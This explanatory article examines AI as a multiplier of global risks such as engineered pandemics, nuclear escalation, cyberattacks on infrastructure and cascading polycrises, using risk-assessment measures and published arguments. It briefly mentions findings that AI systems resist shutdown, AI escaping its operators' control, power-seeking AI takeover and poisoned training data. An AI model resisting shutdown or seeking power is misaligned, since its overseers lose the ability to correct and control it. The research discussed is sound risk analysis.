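# AI as a multiplier of other risks in global risk assessment

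## What it means for AI to multiply other risks

Global risk assessment means identifying disasters that could strike much of the world at once and comparing how likely and how bad each would be. Governments, United Nations bodies, business groups and university centres publish these assessments, usually as lists of risks such as pandemics, nuclear war, extreme weather and power grid failures. Many of the lists include artificial intelligence (AI) as a risk in its own right. Some assessors also treat it as a risk multiplier that makes other risks, such as a pandemic or a war, more likely or worse. A risk multiplier is anything that raises the probability or severity of harm from other hazards, whether or not it is also a hazard itself. Climate change has been treated in both ways for about twenty years, and a 2023 United Nations study compared it with AI.

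### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Disaster researchers break a risk into parts, which show where a multiplier can act. When a river floods a town, the floodwater is the hazard. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, from the United Nations disaster office, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, houses and roads the water can reach, so the same flood in an empty valley would harm nobody. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them easy to harm, such as single-storey houses or a hospital generator in the basement.

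Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change without the others. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, so storms drop more rain and the hazard grows. Building on a floodplain raises exposure without changing the river. A town that can't afford to repair its houses becomes more vulnerable, even if floods get no bigger. Often several of these changes happen together. The US National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) describes research from parts of China, where 30 years of rapid urban paving had raised flood peaks and volumes. It also points out that the cost of a flood depends on the value of what people have built in its path. Rising flood losses therefore do not by themselves show that climate change has multiplied the risk.

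A fourth part is the capacity to respond, such as sirens, pumps, rescue crews and money to rebuild. The UN's official vocabulary, UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), lists capacity with the other three as a dimension of disaster risk. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on the worst outcomes of warming, also counts response among the determinants of risk and notes that human responses can make a disaster worse.

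Climate change can act on every part of a risk. It alters how often and how hard hazards strike, how vulnerable people are and who lives in harm's way. It can also weaken the response, because a government that has spent its reserves on one disaster has less for the next. The effects that writers propose for AI fall more heavily on the hazard. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, published by ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for feeding people after global catastrophes, gives climate change and AI as its two examples of a "risk factor or threat multiplier". For AI it mentions heightened nuclear tension, easier engineering of bioweapons and easier cyberattacks on infrastructure, all of which act on the hazard. AI could also act on the other parts of a risk. A city that ran its water, power and hospitals on one AI system would expose all of them to a single failure, and evacuation orders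 forged with AI would weaken the response to a flood.

The hazards on ALLFED's list are also things people do to each other, whereas warming acts first on the weather. That makes AI's influence harder to estimate, because nothing limits how many people will attempt a biological attack in the way that physics limits how much rain a warmer atmosphere can produce.

One hazard can multiply another. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys the electricity supply, leaving people vulnerable to a deadly heat wave soon after. Researchers use the term "cascade" for a chain like this, in which one failure triggers or worsens the next.

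### Threat multipliers and risk factors

A report on climate change by the CNA Corporation (2007), a US nonprofit that does security research, did much to popularize the phrase "threat multiplier". Its advisory board of eleven retired generals and admirals called climate change "a threat multiplier for instability" in volatile regions. They described how harvests fall, disease spreads, water runs short and people move in search of resources. Governments that were already weak cannot cope, and internal conflict and extremism follow. The officers contrasted conventional threats, in which a single opponent acts in a particular way at a particular time, with warming, which would strain many countries at once.

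The board did not estimate how much climate change multiplies other risks. It drew on briefings from climate scientists and intelligence officials and on its members' own careers, and it had in mind the 30 to 40 years it takes to develop new military capabilities. Its chairman, General Gordon Sullivan, argued that commanders who wait for complete certainty meet disaster on the battlefield. That is a fair rule for deciding whether to prepare, but it gives no estimate of how much more likely war becomes. In 2014 the board used stronger language, calling climate change a "catalyst for conflict", as Mogelgaard (2014) reported in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources*.

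Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defined the idea more precisely in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* entry describes such a factor as one that "increases the probability of an existential catastrophe"; a security factor decreases it. Ord measures a risk factor by how much existential risk would fall if it were removed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Ord put the total risk at one in six, so great-power war accounts for roughly one chance in 60, far more than asteroids do, even though an asteroid could end humanity directly.

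Contributions measured this way may not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. Once the first button has removed some of the risk, a second button removes less than it would have alone.

How much a factor matters also depends on the size of the risk it multiplies, and for this reason Ord doubted many stories about "double catastrophes". Two independent disasters with a one-in-100 chance each will coincide only once in 10,000. Even when one disaster makes another likelier, it may add less danger than a factor that slightly raises a much larger risk. Ord put the chance of extinction by a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. If extreme warming had a one-in-20 chance of happening and would make that extinction ten times likelier, it would add less than one chance in 20,000. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If the ordinary strain of climate change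 on governments raised that risk by only a tenth, it would add about one chance in 300.

Ord's overall guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%. Ord called the numbers very rough and acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change was much more dangerous, largely because of its indirect effects. Ord also worried that the concept of a risk factor could be applied too broadly. Almost everything that matters to a society, including education, affects existential risk somehow, so calling something a risk factor means little until someone shows that it is a big one.

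### AI as multiplier and AI as hazard

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied Ord's term to AI, arguing that systems already in use could raise existential risk from other sources. They distinguished this from the older worry about unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with at least human-level general ability whose goals differ from those of the people it affects. That worry concerns a direct AI hazard, in which the AI system itself is the source of harm, for example because it escapes its operators' control and does damage in pursuit of its own goals. By contrast, if a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan the release of a virus, the virus is the hazard and AI has made its release more likely.

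Like climate change, AI can be both a direct risk and a multiplier of other risks. Heat and drought kill people directly and also drive refugees across borders. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discusses language models under the heading of pandemics, because they may enable more people to engineer a pathogen, and then covers AI under its own heading. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) groups loss of control with AI-assisted bioweapons, cyberattacks and mistaken nuclear launches in a single table entry on existential risk.

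Grouping AI's role as a direct source of harm with its role as a multiplier of other risks is a problem when dangers are ranked, though not when they are only listed. A respondent who rates "AI" as a grave risk may have either role in mind. Evidence about one role is also weak evidence about the other. For example, researchers who find that AI systems resist shutdown have learned little about whether those systems help people make weapons.

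Some cases could be classed either as a risk from AI itself or as AI multiplying another risk. For example, software in an early-warning system might mistake sensor noise for incoming missiles, and a government might launch nuclear weapons in response. Although the software's error would prompt the launch, it makes more sense to count this as multiplication, because the nuclear hazard would still exist without the software, only at a lower level.

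### Measuring the multiplication

To say how much an influence multiplies a risk takes two probabilities. The baseline, p₀, is the probability of the harm without the influence, and p₁ is the probability with it. The risk ratio compares them:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

The attributable fraction is the share of the present risk that would vanish without the influence:

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / risk ratio

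A ratio of 2 gives a fraction of 50%. A ratio of 5 gives 80%, meaning four out of five such events would not have happened without the influence.

Both measures come from epidemiology, where the familiar example is smoking and lung cancer. Stone and Allen formally introduced them to climate science in 2005, according to *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017). Climate scientists can't observe the present world without its warming, so they run a climate model many times with human emissions and many times without, and count how often a heat wave of a given severity occurs in each set. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of ‘extreme weather attribution’* describes an early study of the 2003 European heat wave, which found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such heat.

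A factor can make an event much more likely but only slightly more severe. The Russian heat wave of 2010 is an example. According to one estimate, which the National Academies reproduced in 2016, warming turned July heat of that severity from a once-in-99-years event into a once-in-33-years event, a risk ratio of 3. Yet warming supplied only a small part of the extra heat. One team concluded that the heat wave was largely natural, and another that human influence was significant. Their findings are compatible because the first concerned the event's size and the second its frequency. Anyone claiming that AI makes cyberattacks or wars "worse" should likewise specify whether they mean more frequent or more severe.

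A risk ratio can also fall below 1. In a 2026 textbook chapter on the method, Andrew Dessler notes that unusually cool days now have ratios below 1 because warming has made them rarer. AI may likewise reduce some risks, for instance by helping people plan and coordinate disaster responses. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept this possibility but do not examine the benefits, so they describe ways AI could raise existential risk without determining whether it does so on balance.

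The attributable fraction is easy to misread. It is near 100% when the baseline is close to zero, even if the event remains rare. Fractions for separate causes can add up to more than 100%, because if an event needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. A high fraction may also be based on thin evidence. The National Academies committee gave the example of an estimate of 0.8 with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.95. Risk ratios are easier to combine. If AI makes a military crisis twice as likely, and makes any given crisis one and a half times as likely to end in war, it makes the whole sequence three times as likely.

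Even for weather, the method's reliability is limited by the quality of the records and models behind it. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold and the lowest for phenomena such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global models cannot simulate. Attribution of the resulting deaths and losses is still a young field.

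The ratio is harder to estimate for AI. Nobody has a model of world politics that can be run with and without AI, and there have been hardly any engineered pandemics or nuclear wars from which to estimate a baseline. The comparison is also ambiguous. "Without AI" could mean a world with search engines but no chatbots, or a world in which AI stopped improving last year, and the ratio would differ between them.

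### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster beyond the capacity of governments to control. Some definitions add a death toll, commonly at least 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people today. Kemp and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and use "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10%. They concede that both cut-offs are "partly arbitrary". Losses on the scale of the lower cut-off have precedents. Ord cites estimates that the Black Death killed between about 5% and 14% of the people then alive.

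An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or irreversible worldwide collapse. Ord defines the term more broadly, as anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent dystopia. Kemp and colleagues object that applying this definition requires first deciding what humanity's potential is and which values should guide it.

The choice of severity threshold changes the baseline risk, and therefore how much a multiplier matters. Natural pandemics have killed roughly a tenth of humanity more than once, but Ord puts their chance of causing extinction at only one in 10,000 per century. Doubling the danger from natural pandemics would matter a great deal to a health ministry but very little to someone concerned only with human survival.

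### Kinds of evidence

For AI, several kinds of evidence each provide part of what is needed to estimate these probabilities. Causal arguments can show that a route from AI to a given disaster exists and what would have to be true at each step, but not how much risk that route adds. Surveys show how likely or severe selected people think the risks are. Assessments by governments and scientific commissions show what a group of reviewers could agree on after reading the research. Forecasts and risk models estimate the probabilities directly, but depend on the judgment and data that go into them. Controlled experiments measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. They have a real comparison group, but the task is usually far smaller than a catastrophe. Observation can establish whether cyberattacks, power shortages or emissions have grown as AI has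 spread, but determining whether AI caused the growth also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

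## Arguments that AI makes pandemics, war and infrastructure failure more likely

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their causal argument as a graph. It starts with AI as it existed in 2022 and systems that developers already had a clear path to building. Arrows lead from these, through the things that AI changes, to disasters including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental catastrophe and a repressive regime that never falls. None of the routes to nuclear, biological or environmental disaster depends on AI reaching human-level ability.

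Relations between states affect more of the graph than any other factor. If governments treat AI as a race, they grow more hostile to each other, and a war between great powers becomes more likely. Such a war would give them reasons to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones. Racing also tempts developers to skimp on safety, and it draws money and attention away from other dangers. The graph includes AI's effect on cybersecurity only as an influence on relations between states. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, governments will trust each other less.

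AI also changes the balance of power among governments, firms and citizens. Large technology companies can use their wealth and reach to resist regulation, which weakens political decisions about every kind of risk. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments gain power over citizens through facial recognition and other AI surveillance, which could help a repressive regime last indefinitely.

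Another set of arrows starts from the information people rely on. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold attention, as angry or misleading posts often do. People who cannot agree on facts find it harder to make political decisions, follow health advice in a pandemic or act on climate change. Two more arrows lead directly from AI to disasters, because somebody could use it to engineer a pathogen and training it emits carbon. Climate change therefore appears in the graph as one of the disasters that AI makes worse, whereas ALLFED listed it alongside AI as a second multiplier.

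Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also used the graph to roughly compare the importance of different factors. They judged rivalry between states especially important because it was linked to five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance was linked to only one. They called such deductions "speculative at best", and the method can't support firmer conclusions because the number of arrows depends on how finely one divides the subject. Splitting social media into video, news feeds and messaging would triple its arrows, even though the actual risks would be the same. The evidence for the arrows is also uneven. For misinformation they cited Covid-19, but for engineered pathogens they relied mainly on AI's success at predicting protein shapes, and they admitted that they were speculating.

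The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is a more recent version of the argument, written when language models could already write software, analyse scientific papers and help plan complicated projects. The Federation, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, funded and partnered on the project, so the workshops may have attracted people who were already worried.

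The Federation calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat as intent times capability. This resembles the formula disaster researchers use, but the threat is an enemy rather than a hazard such as a flood. The Federation warns against taking the multiplication literally, because enemies adapt when defences change. AI could affect every term, but in most of the Federation's examples it increases capability by helping people do more of what they already wanted to do.

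### Pandemics

To cause a pandemic deliberately, a person or group must learn what to do, obtain or design a pathogen, produce it and release it. The disease must then spread faster than health services can contain it. AI could help at several of these stages.

A language model can gather research relevant to a biological attack from a large, scattered technical literature, explain it and answer follow-up questions. This helps novices most, so chatbots would mainly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Specialized design tools let researchers explore many biological designs cheaply on a computer. They are most useful to people with training and a laboratory, who can build the designs, and could make an attack by those people worse.

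The Federation of American Scientists also warns that AI could make outbreaks harder to respond to. If attackers can move from idea to attempt more quickly, health agencies have less time to detect an outbreak and contain it. They may also struggle to tell whether it is natural, especially if data are scarce or have been tampered with.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that rivalry between states could push governments to develop advanced biological weapons. They cite Ord's observation that the treaty banning such weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. They add that conspiracy theories about vaccines, which spread through social media during Covid-19, could also spread in a deadlier natural pandemic.

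The main objection is that a chatbot cannot do the physical work. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that significant barriers remain, including access to materials, laboratory work and tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. It also points out that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help anyone do harmful laboratory work.

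The protection these barriers give depends on whom AI helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people who want to cause a pandemic have the necessary knowledge, and five of them also have the laboratory skill. AI then gives the knowledge to 90 more. If half of the 90 also had the skill, as in the first group, the number of capable attackers would rise from five to 50. But people who could not find the knowledge on their own have probably never worked in a laboratory either. If only one of the 90 has the skill, the number rises only from five to six, even though ten times as many people have the knowledge.

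Those who worry about AI reply that the laboratory barrier may shrink. An assistant that could look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong would make up for some of the practice that novices lack, and researchers have begun to test such help in trials. Governments can also hire people who already have the skill, so the barrier protects best against a lone novice and hardly at all against a state weapons programme. It also does nothing to limit misinformation during a natural pandemic.

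### War and nuclear weapons

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) developed the argument about war in more detail in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They defined a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least a million people across several regions within minutes to several years, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

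Maas and his co-authors began with swarms of autonomous weapons, drones that select and attack targets without a human operator. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that an attack causing 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million, if each drone cost $100, half of them failed and delivery doubled the total. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and his co-authors doubted that anyone could soon build enough lethal drones for a global catastrophe, and cited a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase only about 2,000 attack drones in ten years. That forecast came before the mass use of drones in Ukraine, so their argument about supply is now much weaker. Their other argument, that governments that want the power to kill millions already have nuclear weapons, holds up better.

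They saw more danger in what AI could do to those nuclear weapons. Much of their analysis concerns nuclear command, control and communications, which means the satellites, radars, data links and people through which a government detects an attack and orders a response. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. A government lets AI take part in the launch decision, either by authorizing a launch or by choosing targets after leaders have ordered one.
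2. AI speeds up a crisis, so leaders have less time to notice a mistake. They may also rush because they believe the other side's AI is faster than it is.
3. AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid or the computers that deliver intelligence.
4. Disinformation made with AI distorts what leaders and the public believe about a crisis.
5. An attacker uses AI to break into nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems contain any AI themselves.
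6. Military AI used elsewhere upsets the balance between nuclear powers. For example, cheap naval drones that can follow missile submarines might persuade one government that it could destroy another's weapons before they were launched.

Using a scheme by the scholar James Johnson, Maas and colleagues distinguish intentional escalation, in which a government strikes because it expects to gain, from three unintentional kinds. A government may act on wrong information, a launch may happen without a proper decision, or a third party may provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Drones that track submarines raise the danger of an intentional strike, and disinformation gives third parties a way to provoke a war between other countries.

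Several of the ways AI could raise these risks depend on a person accepting bad advice. The Federation of American Scientists describes how people under time pressure tend to accept a computer's output, a habit called automation bias, while others who have seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right. Engineers can do little to test for either habit in nuclear crises because there have been so few. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a satellite warning system that wrongly reported an American attack. An officer reading a fluent, confidently worded AI assessment might find it harder to disregard. But the incident can also support the opposite conclusion, because the system that failed contained no modern AI and a better one might not have raised the alarm.

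The argument that AI shortens decision time has a similar weakness. If an analysis that used to take ten minutes takes AI one, leaders have nine more minutes to think. They lose time only if their opponent also moves faster, or if everyone around them comes to expect a quick answer. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this pressure is real, because leaders may fear losing the advantage of striking first or worry that rivals will read a delay as weakness. That is a claim about how governments behave under stress, and researchers have tried to examine parts of it in simulated crises.

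A cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional military operation could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike, because some countries run their conventional and nuclear forces through the same equipment. Attackers could also corrupt the data that an AI warning system learns from or receives. The Federation adds that mere suspicion of such tampering could do harm, since a government that no longer trusts its warnings may assume the worst.

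Competition between governments makes all of this more likely. Maas and colleagues use the phrase "technology roulette", from former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, to describe governments adopting unsafe technology too early as they compete for an advantage. The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaders who expect a rival to gain a permanent lead in AI might cut back safety testing or attack the rival's data centres, even if the rival would never have gained that lead. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* lists great-power war and nuclear instability among the problems that military AI could make worse.

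How soon these military risks matter depends on how quickly armed forces adopt AI. Maas and colleagues gave several reasons to expect delay, including procurement rules poorly suited to how software companies work, and accidents that would reduce early enthusiasm. When they wrote, most military uses of AI were in areas such as logistics and training. They found few governments interested in automating a nuclear launch, and senior US officials had said that a human would always take part in the decision. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, nonetheless calls the integration of AI into nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk. The two positions are compatible if governments that refuse to automate the launch still add AI to the warning and analysis that come before it.

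Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a general case that AI will be adopted slowly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which raised factory output only after owners reorganized their factories around it, and they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes, among other things, the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

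Militaries already use AI in conventional war for much more than logistics. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* overview, several countries now use it on the battlefield to support commanders' decisions. The Federation of American Scientists gives Ukraine and Russia as examples of how fighting speeds up experiments with autonomous weapons. Nuclear command may well change more slowly, but five of the six routes remain open even if every government keeps AI out of the launch decision, because they work through haste, supporting systems, disinformation, cyberattacks or the wider military balance.

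AI could make war more likely even if much of the talk about it is hype, as sceptics believe. A government that overestimates its AI may rely on a system that does not work, and a rival that believes the same claims may panic.

### Infrastructure failure

The Federation of American Scientists considers cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and financial networks perhaps the most immediate way for AI to contribute to a disaster. In the 2022 graph, cyberattacks mattered only because they damaged relations between governments. This difference is largely because the graph was about threats to humanity's survival, and a long power cut could kill many people without being one.

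A cyberattacker has to find a weakness in a system, develop a way to exploit it, get in and keep going while defenders respond. Each stage used to take skilled people a lot of time. AI can do part of this work, which makes attacks less expensive and lets one group pursue more targets at once. Cyberattacks have no close equivalent to the laboratory work that slows a biological attack, because nearly all the work happens on computers and software costs almost nothing to copy.

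Cyberattacks could do great damage even before AI helped with them. NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, spread automatically far beyond its original target and caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. Cheaper attacks would add to a risk that is already high. When Maas and colleagues wrote, they knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. By 2026, the Federation could cite a report from the AI company Anthropic on an espionage campaign orchestrated with AI.

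The most serious objection is that defenders can use the same tools. A company can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before anyone else finds them. It can also inspect its own code openly, which an outsider usually cannot. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their view of misuse depends on this balance between attack and defence. They doubt that AI will quickly replace workers because adoption is slow, but they do not use slow adoption to argue that society can withstand misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

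The counterargument is that defenders must still repair the weaknesses they find. A hospital may take months to update a machine that patients depend on, while an attacker may need only one machine that nobody has updated. Slow adoption then works against the defender. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many critical systems remain poorly protected even though attack tools have been spreading for years. Maas and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI would strengthen defence as much as attack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leaned towards the view that it would help attackers more, but called the matter disputed. The effect may also vary between organisations. AI could make a large bank with its own security staff safer while leaving a small water company more exposed.

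AI can also cause infrastructure to fail without an attack if many operators come to depend on the same thing. The Federation of American Scientists describes how governments and armed forces rely on commercial cloud companies, which rely on specialized chips, undersea cables and steady electricity. Damage to any of these can disable AI systems that seemed unrelated. The Federation is writing about clouds and chips, but the same reasoning applies to companies that all run the same AI model.

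Sharing an AI model could be dangerous even if the model is good. Suppose ten electricity companies supply a country, each with its own control system and a one-in-100 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten companies fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten switch to one AI model that is ten times more reliable but fails everywhere at once, each company can expect a failure only once in 1,000 years. The average customer is better off, but the chance of a nationwide blackout has risen from practically zero to one in 1,000 each year.

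Such a shared failure could begin with an ordinary error or with tampering. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a case in which corrupting 8% of the training data for a system that recommends drug doses changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. The harm would be limited to one hospital if that hospital had trained the system for its own use, but if a thousand hospitals used it, patients in all of them could receive the wrong dose before anyone noticed the pattern.

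Operators depend on AI to different degrees. Many still have older equipment or staff who can take over by hand, and companies that buy the same model may connect it to different machines. These differences limit how far a single failure can spread, but they could disappear without anyone intending it, because each company saves money by retiring its old equipment and has little reason to consider the damage from a failure that also hits all its competitors.

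### From a possible route to an amount of risk

Showing how a disaster could happen helps people prevent it, because blocking any necessary step stops it from happening that way. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. AI could make it easier for a terrorist group to plan such an attack, so getting the material would become the main remaining obstacle. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to guard radioactive material more closely, whether AI has raised the risk by 5% or by 500%.

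A government can also keep its nuclear communications separate from its conventional ones, so that an attack on the conventional system is not mistaken for an attack on the nuclear one. AI companies can delay wide release of tools that favour attackers and let defenders use them first, as the Federation recommends. Hospitals can keep staff who know how to work without computers.

These arguments do not establish the size of the risk. Describing a step does not show whether AI makes it 20% more likely or 2%, or whether defensive uses of AI have made it less likely than before. Listing six routes to nuclear war does not show that AI adds more risk than one route would, since a single strong route can matter more than five weak ones. Detail can also mislead, because each extra step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

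Neither side claims to have measured the risk. The Federation treats its worst cases as stress tests for policy and leaves open how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and say they have not tried to assign probabilities to it. The two sides could agree on every step by which AI might contribute to a disaster and still disagree about whether it doubles the danger or hardly changes it.

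## Theories of how AI-related harms could cascade

A country can usually survive a major cyberattack, a rise in unemployment or a surge in false news. Some researchers worry that AI could cause several such harms at once, each weakening the country's ability to deal with the rest. If they are right, AI could contribute to a global catastrophe without ever helping anyone engineer a pathogen or start a nuclear war.

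### Bales's polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales set out this idea as three premises in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a group of crises that make each other worse, so they do more damage together than they would separately.

Bales's first premise, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. These could include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, though the premise doesn't require all of them. Bales concedes that the number of harms, like the number of arrows in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph, depends on how one divides the subject, and asks only that the division be natural and useful. The evidence varies from harm to harm. When Bales finished writing in February 2025, disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change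 election results, and language models' hacking skills were still rudimentary. The AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported suggests that the evidence for harm from cyberattacks has since grown stronger.

INTERACTION is the premise that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales mentions some particular pairs. For instance, hackers using AI might steal the knowledge needed to build weapons. But the main argument is more general: some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to any challenge at all. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

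- Unemployment and inequality weaken the state. More people compete for elite positions than there are positions to fill, and those who miss out turn against the system with support from a resentful public.
- Dealing with AI harms uses up money, staff and attention. At its peaks, Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity, and people who live through one disaster after another may give up trying to prepare.
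- Rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

Response capacity matters so much because a government relies on much the same officials, budgets and public trust to deal with a flood as with a cyberattack. If AI wears these down, it also worsens hazards that have nothing to do with AI. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, but this is the model's most important claim for assessing AI as a risk multiplier.

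The last premise, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales suggests three routes, and in each, the harms that AI multiplies include other harms from AI. Power might become so concentrated that a dictatorship or a few companies could keep it indefinitely. Competition might push governments and firms to hand more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back. Or power-seeking AI systems might take over, which would be easier in a society already in disarray.

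Bales calls these routes speculative, and this is the weakest of the premises, because someone could accept that AI harms will interact badly and still expect a few decades of hardship rather than a permanent collapse. Bales claims only that the whole model is plausible enough to deserve study, as NASA engineers study how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Bales sets aside AI's benefits, and so leaves open whether AI overall strengthens or weakens society's capacity to respond.

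### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished two ways in which AI might end civilization. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a further shock, possibly one that a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

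Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of all wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and the false stories they already believe make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

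The scenario shows what an accumulative catastrophe might look like, but almost everything in it has gone badly before the attack begins, so it gives little indication of how likely such a catastrophe is. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to build models of these interactions and check them against history and experiments.

She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The comparison leaves out repair. Carbon dioxide from a power station can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas a company can recover from a cyberattack in weeks and may have better security afterwards. AI harms accumulate only if they do damage faster than people repair it. That seems more likely for public trust, which is slow to rebuild, than for computer networks.

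The distinction affects what governments should do. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI development, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. An accumulative catastrophe would call for many regulators, each watching its own sector and sharing data with the others. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the same distinction to argue that an existing model of how humanity might survive AI covers too few of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

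### Feedback, thresholds and shared dependence

Both theories draw on the study of systemic risk, the potential for one failure to spread until a whole system fails. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) combined this research with work on global catastrophes in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They treat both AI and climate change as hazards that human society produces, unlike an asteroid, and expect much of the danger from each to come from amplification, in which a hazard triggers far more damage than it causes directly. In March 2021, for example, one container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

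One source of amplification is feedback, in which the effects of a change in a system either shrink that change (stabilizing feedback) or enlarge it (destabilizing feedback). Bales gives an example of destabilizing feedback in which disinformation damages the economy, people lose their jobs and become alienated, and they then believe more disinformation. The total damage from such a loop can still level off. If the first round does 100 units of damage and each later round does half as much as the one before, the total approaches 200. If each does nine-tenths as much, it approaches 1,000. If the rounds don't shrink at all, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. Estimating the damage from a feedback loop therefore requires measuring how strong the loop is.

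People's responses can also create feedback. When world food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

A threshold is a point beyond which a small push causes a large change that is hard to reverse. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture society as a ball in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a larger one sends it over the ridge into another valley, which might represent a collapsed society. Slow damage makes the valley shallower, so a push that was once too small can carry the ball over the ridge. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a collapse can therefore result from both years of minor harm and the final shock.

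Shared dependence means that many people or organizations rely on the same thing. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. The electricity companies that switch to one AI model are in the same position, as is the world's food supply, which increasingly relies on a few staple grains, companies and exporting countries. Trade makes famine less likely when one region has a bad harvest, but more likely when a major supplier fails. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect AI in farming to increase the food supply's dependence on technology.

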